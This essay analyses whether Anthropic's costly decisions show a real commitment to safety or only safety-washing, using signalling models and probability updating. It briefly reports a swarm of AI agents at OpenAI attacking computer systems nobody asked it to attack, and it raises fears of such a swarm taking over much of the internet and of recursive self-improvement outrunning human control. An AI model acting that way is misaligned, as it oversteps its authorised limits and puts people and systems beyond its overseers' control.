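Some early supporters say they understood that Anthropic would stay slightly behind its rivals. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen says he discussed the matter with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but sell access only to second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, reportedly had the same impression.

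The first two versions of Claude fit that description, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier. Many of its later models have done the same.

No public document contains the promise. The closest is *Core views on AI safety*, which says that Anthropic aims to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and cites the delay of the first Claude. Some Anthropic employees later said that staying behind had been a rough strategic priority for a while but never an explicit commitment. Moskovitz and Branwen may have heard a firmer promise than Amodei meant to make, Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may have let a reassuring impression stand because it was useful. The conversations that would settle the question are private.

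Two people with no obvious reason to coordinate described much the same policy, so Amodei probably said something close to it. Even on the explanation most charitable to him, Anthropic benefited from a belief that it did not publicly correct when it changed course. People relied partly on that belief when deciding whether to invest in the company, work there or defend it.

Keeping to the policy would have been extremely expensive, because most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from its newest models and many customers would not have accepted a second-best model. Anthropic did not make this sacrifice, which was probably the largest available to it, far larger than the Chinese sales or the Pentagon contract.

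Amodei's defence rests on what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure then makes competitors copy them. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that this works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission.

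### Investment from the Gulf

In a leaked July 2025 memo, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy. He had argued in an earlier essay that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to prevent authoritarian governments from abusing it.

In the memo, Amodei worried that potential investors in later rounds would gain "some soft power" over the company, and that it might be hard to raise the largest possible sums without granting them other things. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, which he thought was probably "many billions", and to refuse any further demands.

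Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the $13 billion round that Anthropic announced that September. MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcements how much either invested.

Refusing Gulf money might have cost Anthropic less than the amount offered. An investor receives shares for its money, so a company that turns one away loses only the difference between that offer and the next best. If a Gulf fund offered $2 billion and other investors would have supplied the same money at a share price 5% lower, refusing would have cost the existing shareholders about $100 million. That is in the same range as the estimated cost of the rule against Chinese ownership. But Amodei feared that other investors might not supply enough, in which case refusing would have left Anthropic a smaller company.

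Amodei wrote the memo for employees, so it is more candid than a public statement would have been. It shows him recognising that the money conflicted with a principle he had published, and choosing the money anyway. The decision concerned geopolitics, so it weakens the claim that Anthropic keeps its distance from authoritarian states more than it weakens the claim that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model.

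### Pacing the frontier

On 5 June, Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily ..." frontier AI development. The company had just raised $65 billion and filed confidentially for its stock market listing.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, and Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

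He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps. The other two, which would slow development, depended on other people. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the plan as a whole was not a sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone might have helped it keep its lead, although OpenAI was already catching up that quarter.

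The prospectus followed six weeks later. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that pacing is "not something they will do on their own" and that the business depends on recursive self-improvement, the first danger in Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's conduct in November partly contradicts that reading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. The company also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

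The delay could cost Anthropic roughly $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion in sales, which would make it one of the company's costliest acts of restraint. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $6.3 billion from its newer models every six weeks. The estimate assumes that the next model reaches customers six weeks late and that between 5% and 20% of that spending goes to competitors as a result. The true figure could be much lower, since Anthropic can use the idle chips for customers or other research and may make up some of the time later. Outsiders also have only Amodei's word that pre-training would otherwise have begun in November.

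Under a second, much weaker measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He calls the shorter period an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will take six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days. The delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

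Amodei has said he thinks safety requires 60 days, but he adopted 14. The gap is useful evidence because he named both numbers. Competitive pressure is the obvious explanation, and a committed chief executive might feel it as strongly as any other. Still, the gap shows roughly the most Anthropic will currently do alone, even about the danger Amodei describes as most urgent.

### Giving the proceeds away

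Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their defenders could reasonably say that people who plan to give away most of their fortunes are not building AI to get rich. But the founders can revoke these pledges, so for now the pledges depend on the founders' word and on the embarrassment of breaking it.

Even if a founder keeps his pledge, he still has a strong interest in growth. If his stake is worth $10 billion, he keeps $2 billion and his causes receive $8 billion. If the company doubles in value, he keeps $4 billion and they receive $16 billion. A founder who cares deeply about those causes may want a higher share price even more than a selfish owner would. The pledges are therefore decent evidence about the founders' personal greed but poor evidence about whether they would delay a profitable model.

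The same is true of the gift to the public benefit fund. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion, far more than everything else on Amodei's list combined. The gift changes who receives the wealth Anthropic creates, without changing how or how fast the company creates it.

### Whether staying ahead serves safety

Anthropic defends its decisions about its scaling policy, frontier releases and investors with the same argument, that a careful company does more good at the front of the field than behind it. The argument has some force, because safety researchers need access to the strongest models and a company that falls far behind has little influence over its competitors or the government. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become more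 interested in the practice. He also points out that the White House called for embedded evaluators across the industry soon after Anthropic adopted them.

But one of the best examples of a race to the top came in December 2023, when OpenAI published a safety framework resembling Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy while Claude was still weaker than GPT-4. Amodei says in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that Anthropic is in two races and draws its competitors into both, one to adopt better safety practices and one to build superintelligence sooner. He believes even the best practices on offer are inadequate, and if he is right, spreading them isn't worth speeding up the race to superintelligence.

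The argument also makes Anthropic's conduct harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a committed firm turned down a $300 million sale because restraint and goodwill together were worth $350 million to it. Suppose the firm also believes that the extra revenue would do $60 million worth of good by helping it stay at the frontier. The sale is now worth $360 million to the firm, more than declining is, so it makes the sale, as a reputation-seeking firm would. An observer can no longer tell the two firms apart, even though the committed firm values restraint as much as before.

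Nearly anything profitable can be justified by the argument that revenue pays for compute, compute keeps Anthropic at the frontier, and being at the frontier gives it influence over safety. The argument supports Gulf investment, larger chip orders and an earlier launch. It would also justify accepting the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic refused, so its leaders evidently do not always act on it. But they have not said how much of a lead is enough, or how much safety would be too much to give up for it.

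Amodei names one limit, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely. That depends on its leaders changing their beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe and which the leaders have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to resist. The 2023 policy had tied a pause to test results and the state of the company's precautions, which outsiders could at least partly check.

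## Can costly signals rule out safety-washing?

Anthropic's defenders rarely spell out how giving up a sale answers the charge of safety-washing. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The decisions had a net cost, and Anthropic expected it.
2. A reputation-seeking firm would not have paid that cost.
3. Anthropic paid it out of concern for safety.
4. The same concern will govern later and larger choices.

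Each premise builds on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. If the first premise is 80% likely, and each later one is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four premises hold is only about 41%.

### Net cost and the patient imitator

The first premise probably holds for some of the decisions and fails for others. The advertising pledge and the restriction on Mythos may each have brought in as much as they cost. The ownership rule probably cost Anthropic about $100 million a year. Refusing the Pentagon's terms put several hundred million dollars of expected revenue at risk, based on illustrative odds.

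The premise doesn't depend on exact figures, since Amodei knew of Hegseth's threats when he refused and Anthropic's rivals have since taken up classified work. A sceptic can still object to the estimates on the grounds that Anthropic supplied most of the figures behind them and had reasons to make them large.

The second premise is harder to defend, because a firm with no commitment to safety might accept a loss now to exploit people's trust later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they cannot see. Only actions can show that a person is reliable, so that person benefits from behaving well and building a reputation. In some situations, the person then benefits from using that reputation to take advantage of those who trust them.

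Patell and Guest (2026) describe a more serious version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that making a large sacrifice up front would not work. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it has the upper hand, so it would make the same sacrifice. A costly signal is informative when insincere senders find it less worthwhile than sincere ones do, which is the reverse of this case.

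The same reversal could happen with a company. In the earlier example, a firm declined a sale worth $300 million for a reward of $100 million, which only a committed firm would do. Suppose that a trusted firm could also save $250 million later by skipping safety work that nobody checks any more. A committed firm would never skip the work, but a reputation-seeking firm would add the savings to its reward, for a total of $350 million, and so would decline the sale too.

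The best reply is that such a plan would be hard to carry out. Anthropic's leaders would have to keep up the pretence for years in front of employees who joined because of safety and can leave or talk to journalists. An imitator should also avoid gambles that could ruin the company before it benefits from the pretence, and Anthropic's finance chief feared that the Pentagon dispute would scare off investors. OpenAI, Google and xAI had the same chance to gain a reputation by refusing, but none refused. The second premise is therefore fairly plausible for the Pentagon refusal, but much less so for decisions that didn't threaten the company's survival.

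Tests with higher stakes also reveal more. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated communication between two parties whose interests may differ, and finds that when the potential conflict is large, the stakes of the relationship rise over time. A patient company that only pretends to care about safety can pass the early tests because little is at stake, so outsiders should put most weight on the later ones.

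### Which motives explain the decisions

People may give up money for many reasons besides safety. The table compares four motives. "Patient profit" means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. "Neutral" means the motive gives no particular reason to make or avoid the choice.

| Decision | Catastrophic risk | Civil liberties | National loyalty | Patient profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Claude in 2022 | Predicts it | Neutral | Neutral | Against, since it risked the lead in consumer AI |
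| Barring Chinese-controlled customers | Partly, since copied models may lack safeguards | Partly, through fear of state surveillance | Predicts it | Partly, since it may hinder copying |
| Keeping out advertisements | Neutral | Weakly, through privacy | Neutral | Predicts it |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Weakly, since current AI is unreliable in weapons | Predicts it | Divided | Mostly against, given the threats |
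| Restricting Mythos | Predicts it | Neutral | Predicts it, since the model could help attack American systems | Predicts it |
| Postponing the next model's training in November 2026 | Predicts it | Neutral | Against, since it gives foreign rivals time | Mostly against |

Fear of catastrophe is the only motive that clearly predicts the first and last decisions, but their costs are especially uncertain. The Pentagon refusal is much better documented, but it mainly suggests concern for civil liberties.

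Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon are mixed evidence that national loyalty motivates the company. A patriotic company might give its country's military whatever it asks for. But Anthropic's surveillance limit protects only people in the United States, and the company supports lawful foreign intelligence work. A firm that cared equally about everyone's privacy would find that distinction hard to justify.

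Many arguments for the refusal address whether it was right, not what it reveals about Anthropic. The podcaster Rob Wiblin defends Anthropic and its supporters against charges that they are hypocritical, naive and anti-democratic. He could be right on all three counts without the refusal showing how Anthropic would treat a dangerous model. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two reasons for taking Anthropic's side. The first is a general objection to the government targeting a domestic company with a defence meant for foreign spies. The second is that Anthropic is "the most safety-conscious AI company" and likely to do much of the research on aligning AI before superintelligence arrives. A reader could accept the first reason and reject the second.

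Defenders can reply that willingness to lose money for a principle is a fairly general trait. Anthropic's leaders kept two contract limits while the government was blacklisting the company, which shows that they can withstand pressure, and they might do so again over a dangerous model. This argument seems right but limited, and a company that always gave in would be more worrying.

But some of the motives in the table conflict. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China has a reason not to pause, even when a pause would be safer. Strong evidence of national loyalty, such as the ownership rule, could therefore make an observer slightly less confident that Anthropic would stop work on a dangerous model.

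### Whether past restraint predicts larger choices

Patell and Guest give two reasons a promise of restraint may not last. One is type shift, in which new people take over or the same people change their aims. The other is power shift, in which the gains from breaking the promise outgrow any penalty that seemed large at the start. They wrote about a state that might become powerful enough to ignore everyone else. The comparison is loose because a company remains subject to courts and customers, but both problems affect Anthropic.

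Anthropic had about 50 employees when Amodei held back Claude, and it has about 5,300 now. Even if nobody had left, fewer than 1% of its current staff would have been there for that decision. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that it had struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

The founders still have control, which is the main reason to expect continuity in Anthropic's leadership. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the Long-Term Benefit Trust will run Anthropic once enough of them leave, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees have no shares to protect, so they might resist investors better than the founders do. But Anthropic made its sacrifices under Amodei and his colleagues, so those sacrifices are little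 evidence of what the trustees would do.

For now, the founders could also remove the trust, though NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would take all seven of them and a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests could unite founders and employees against the trustees.

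Employees would have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though some surely hold far more. If news of a safety delay lowered the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the later share price.

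Outside shareholders add to the pressure, although Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) cites the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has more freedom to refuse such an offer. But experts told Ortutay that it also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society, so its directors could probably justify accepting one too. Ortutay also notes that Google featured the motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and Google deleted its pledge on weapons two decades later.

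On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Breaking that promise in public will embarrass him. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests a more specific test for investors: whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

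The amounts at stake have grown much faster than the sacrifices. If falling permanently behind its rivals would halve Anthropic's value, it would lose $750 billion at the listing price. That is a thousand times the $750 million that Amodei could have expected to lose by refusing the Pentagon, on the higher illustrative estimate. In the signalling model, a sacrifice shows only that the firm values restraint at least as much as the net cost. Evidence that Anthropic would give up $750 million therefore doesn't show whether the most it would give up is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

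Defenders can reasonably reply that the value a committed firm places on restraint is not fixed, since preventing a catastrophe matters more to it than keeping two clauses in a contract. A firm may also judge a loss by its size relative to the business. The estimated $750 million was about 5% of the run rate in February 2026. At the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, the same share would be $3.4 billion. A firm willing to lose that much would accept a three-month delay of its newest models if 5% or 20% of the spending on them went elsewhere, but not if 40% did.

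Anthropic's choices since the stakes grew are the best evidence of whether it is safety-washing. Its defenders can point to the training run it postponed, which may cost it $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion in sales. Critics can cite Amodei's decision to wait 14 days before using a frontier model in AI research, even though he recommends waiting at least 60.

### Updating on more than one decision

None of the four premises is certain, so each decision can only raise or lower an observer's confidence that Anthropic is committed to safety. The size of that change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the decision if the firm is committed divided by its probability if the firm is seeking reputation. The observer multiplies their earlier odds that the firm is committed by this ratio to get the new odds.

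With the earlier illustrative percentages, 60% for a committed firm and 20% for a reputation-seeking firm, the ratio is 3. One sacrifice therefore takes an observer from even odds to 75% confidence that the firm is committed. A second sacrifice raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, only if it is still three times as likely from a committed firm once the first is taken into account.

This is correct only if, for each kind of firm, making the first sacrifice does not change the chance of making the second. The advertising pledge and the Pentagon refusal came three weeks apart, and both might please corporate customers who want a principled supplier. Suppose that one in five reputation-seeking firms has such customers and always makes sacrifices of this kind, while the rest never do. A reputation-seeking firm still has a 20% chance of making the first sacrifice, but one that makes the first is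 certain to make the second.

The second ratio therefore has to use the chance of the second sacrifice among firms that have already made the first:

odds after both = starting odds × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The table starts from even odds and a first ratio of 3.

| How the two decisions are related | Committed firm makes the second after the first | Reputation-seeking firm makes the second after the first | Second ratio | Confidence after both |
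|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 60% | 20% | 3 | 90% |
| Partly the same cause | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 80% |
| Entirely the same cause | 100% | 100% | 1 | 75% |
| Same cause for reputation-seeking firms only | 60% | 100% | 0.6 | 64% |

In the last row, the second sacrifice lowers the observer's confidence from 75% to 64%. A committed firm in this case decides each time on the merits and sometimes takes the money, so a firm that gives up money at every public opportunity may have customers who reward it for doing so.

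Decisions provide stronger combined evidence of a commitment to safety when they please different audiences. The ownership rule appealed to people in Washington who wanted a harder line on China, while the Pentagon refusal angered many officials there. A single plan to win political favour would not explain both. Keeping business customers' data for 30 days annoyed some of the companies that a reputation for caution should attract, so it adds some independent evidence too.

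Multiplying finite likelihood ratios never produces certainty. A combined ratio of 100 raises an observer's confidence from 50% to 99%, but raises a sceptic's from 1% to only about 50%, so two reasonable people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about Anthropic. To rule out that it is a reputation-seeking firm, Anthropic would have to do something that no such firm would ever do. Examples are hard to think of, because a reputation-seeking firm might make the same sacrifice if it were unusually patient or overestimated the goodwill it would gain.

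How much doubt is acceptable depends on what people are relying on Anthropic for. A 5% chance that the company is insincere should hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot to edit letters, but it matters much more to a government that plans to leave decisions about catastrophic risk to the company.

### Sincere firms can still mislead

Safety-washing can create false impressions about a product as well as about a company's priorities. Even perfect evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would settle only the question of priorities. *Beware safety-washing* mentions a Forbes typology of "ethics washing" that includes people who mislead out of ignorance, people whose good motives have stretched or slipped, people who spin the truth, and people who brazenly lie. People in the first two groups could give up a lot of revenue for safety and still mislead the public about how safe a product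 is.

Sincerity may also improve safety only modestly, because sincere people can still make mistakes and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Suppose safeguards are adequate at 70% of sincere companies and 50% of insincere ones. An observer who is 50% confident that a company is sincere should then be 60% confident that its safeguards are adequate. If the observer becomes 90% confident that the company is sincere, confidence in its safeguards should rise only to 68%.

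A costly sacrifice can even make people too trusting. A hospital manager who admires Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon might assume that Claude's medical summaries need less checking, although that dispute had nothing to do with their accuracy. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. It also notes that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results. Forgone revenue has the same limitation, since it doesn't measure whether anyone benefited from the sacrifice.

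Khlaaf's criticism would also still apply if Anthropic's motives were proven good. In its account of the criticism, the AI Now Institute adds that, according to cybersecurity researchers, someone recently used Claude to steal Mexican government data. Turning away Chinese-owned firms and advertisers would not have prevented this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, described a more extreme criticism. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is one critic's report of what his acquaintances believe, but their view does not require Anthropic's leaders to be insincere. If building superhuman AI is extremely dangerous, the most capable company could be the most dangerous one even if it is also the most careful.

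Anthropic has a fair defence against the charge of misleading people about its products. It publishes long reports on Claude's weaknesses, and in its prospectus, quoted by NPR, it warns that there is "no assurance" its safeguards will prove adequate. Few investors could complain that the company told them its models were safe. But most users never read a prospectus, and they are more likely to hear remarks like Amodei's at the listing, that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Both statements can be true, but a user who hears only Amodei's may trust Claude more than the prospectus would justify.

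### Signals that would say more

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers several considerations for judging a signal of good intentions, including how easily someone could send it without doing what it stands for, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning shifts as incentives change.

Withholding a model has probably become a weaker signal in this way. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how OpenAI announced in February 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued publicly for this approach, and Amodei led the team that built the model. By the time Anthropic restricted Mythos seven years later, any large AI company could have known that such announcements attract attention.

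A binding commitment would be harder to fake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts something as a commitment only if going back on it is impossible or significantly costly. Anthropic's current scaling policy hardly meets that definition. The Next Web reports that the February version commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

Escrow, which Patell and Guest discuss for states, can make a commitment costly to break. Anthropic could place shares with an independent trustee and forfeit them if it released a model before completing an agreed set of tests. It would get the shares back if it kept its word, so the arrangement would cost little for a firm that meant to do so.

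The escrow would have to be large enough that Anthropic's expected loss from breaking its promise exceeded the gain. Delaying all its newest models for three months could cost Anthropic up to $4.6 billion of gross profit, by the earlier estimate. If outsiders had a one-in-four chance of detecting a broken promise, the escrow would need to hold more than $18.4 billion, or about 1.2% of the company at its listing valuation. If an auditor raised the chance of detection to 90%, a little over $5.1 billion would be enough. The forfeited shares would also have to go to someone the founders did not want to help, since losing them to a favourite charity would be little penalty. Even a well-designed escrow of this size would not deter a company that thought delay would cost it $750 billion.

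Outside audits would help detect safety-washing, and they would provide evidence about product safety as well as motive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous third-party checks of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It also proposes assurance levels so that readers would know what they must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and products.

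An audit would be a much stronger signal if the auditor could stop a release. Suppose each blocked release costs a company $1 billion. A careful company that expects the auditor to block 5% of its releases would expect to lose an average of $50 million per release, while a careless one that expects 40% to be blocked would expect to lose $400 million. If customers spend an extra $200 million on an audited release, only the careful company will agree to the audit. As with the earlier promise never to release an untested model, the signal would be profitable and still informative.

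This works only if the company cannot choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. The auditor's authority would also have to cover models that Anthropic uses internally. Otherwise, a company could obey every order not to release a model while using that model to build a more powerful one, which is the danger Amodei describes as most urgent.

Chakravorti suggests another kind of disclosure, a "Public Risk Statement" on how Anthropic's products harm people other than its shareholders. It would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. A company whose products do little harm would lose less by publishing such a statement than one with a bad record. But Anthropic would presumably write it, so it would reveal little unless outsiders could verify it.

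Sacrifices that nobody was meant to see would be especially good evidence of motive, but a company cannot produce them on request. Anthropic could instead leave sealed records of its launch decisions with an outside body that would publish all of them after ten years, so that the company could not choose only the flattering ones. Its leaders might still behave better, or write more carefully, knowing that people would eventually read the records. A court might also demand the records sooner, which would give the company's lawyers a reason to oppose the idea.

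Some people concerned about AI safety want Anthropic to prepare large costly signals. They worry that the public will dismiss a sincere warning about AI as hype, because companies make so many claims. One proposal is for Anthropic's leaders to be ready to give up personal wealth or power if that would help pass a particular safety policy. The founders have a lot to offer, since NPR puts each of their stakes at more than $20 billion. Such a conditional offer would be better evidence of their commitment to safety than their existing pledges to charity, because it would tie the loss to a policy that might slow their own company.

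Anthropic could also extend its wait before using a new frontier model for AI research from 14 days to the 60 that Amodei recommends. The extra 46 days would bring it few customers and do nothing for civil liberties or America's lead over China, so fear of catastrophe would be almost the only reason to accept them. CSET warns that several signals sent together can contradict one another, and the current 14-day wait is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary. But even a firm committed to safety might refuse to wait longer alone, for fear of being overtaken.
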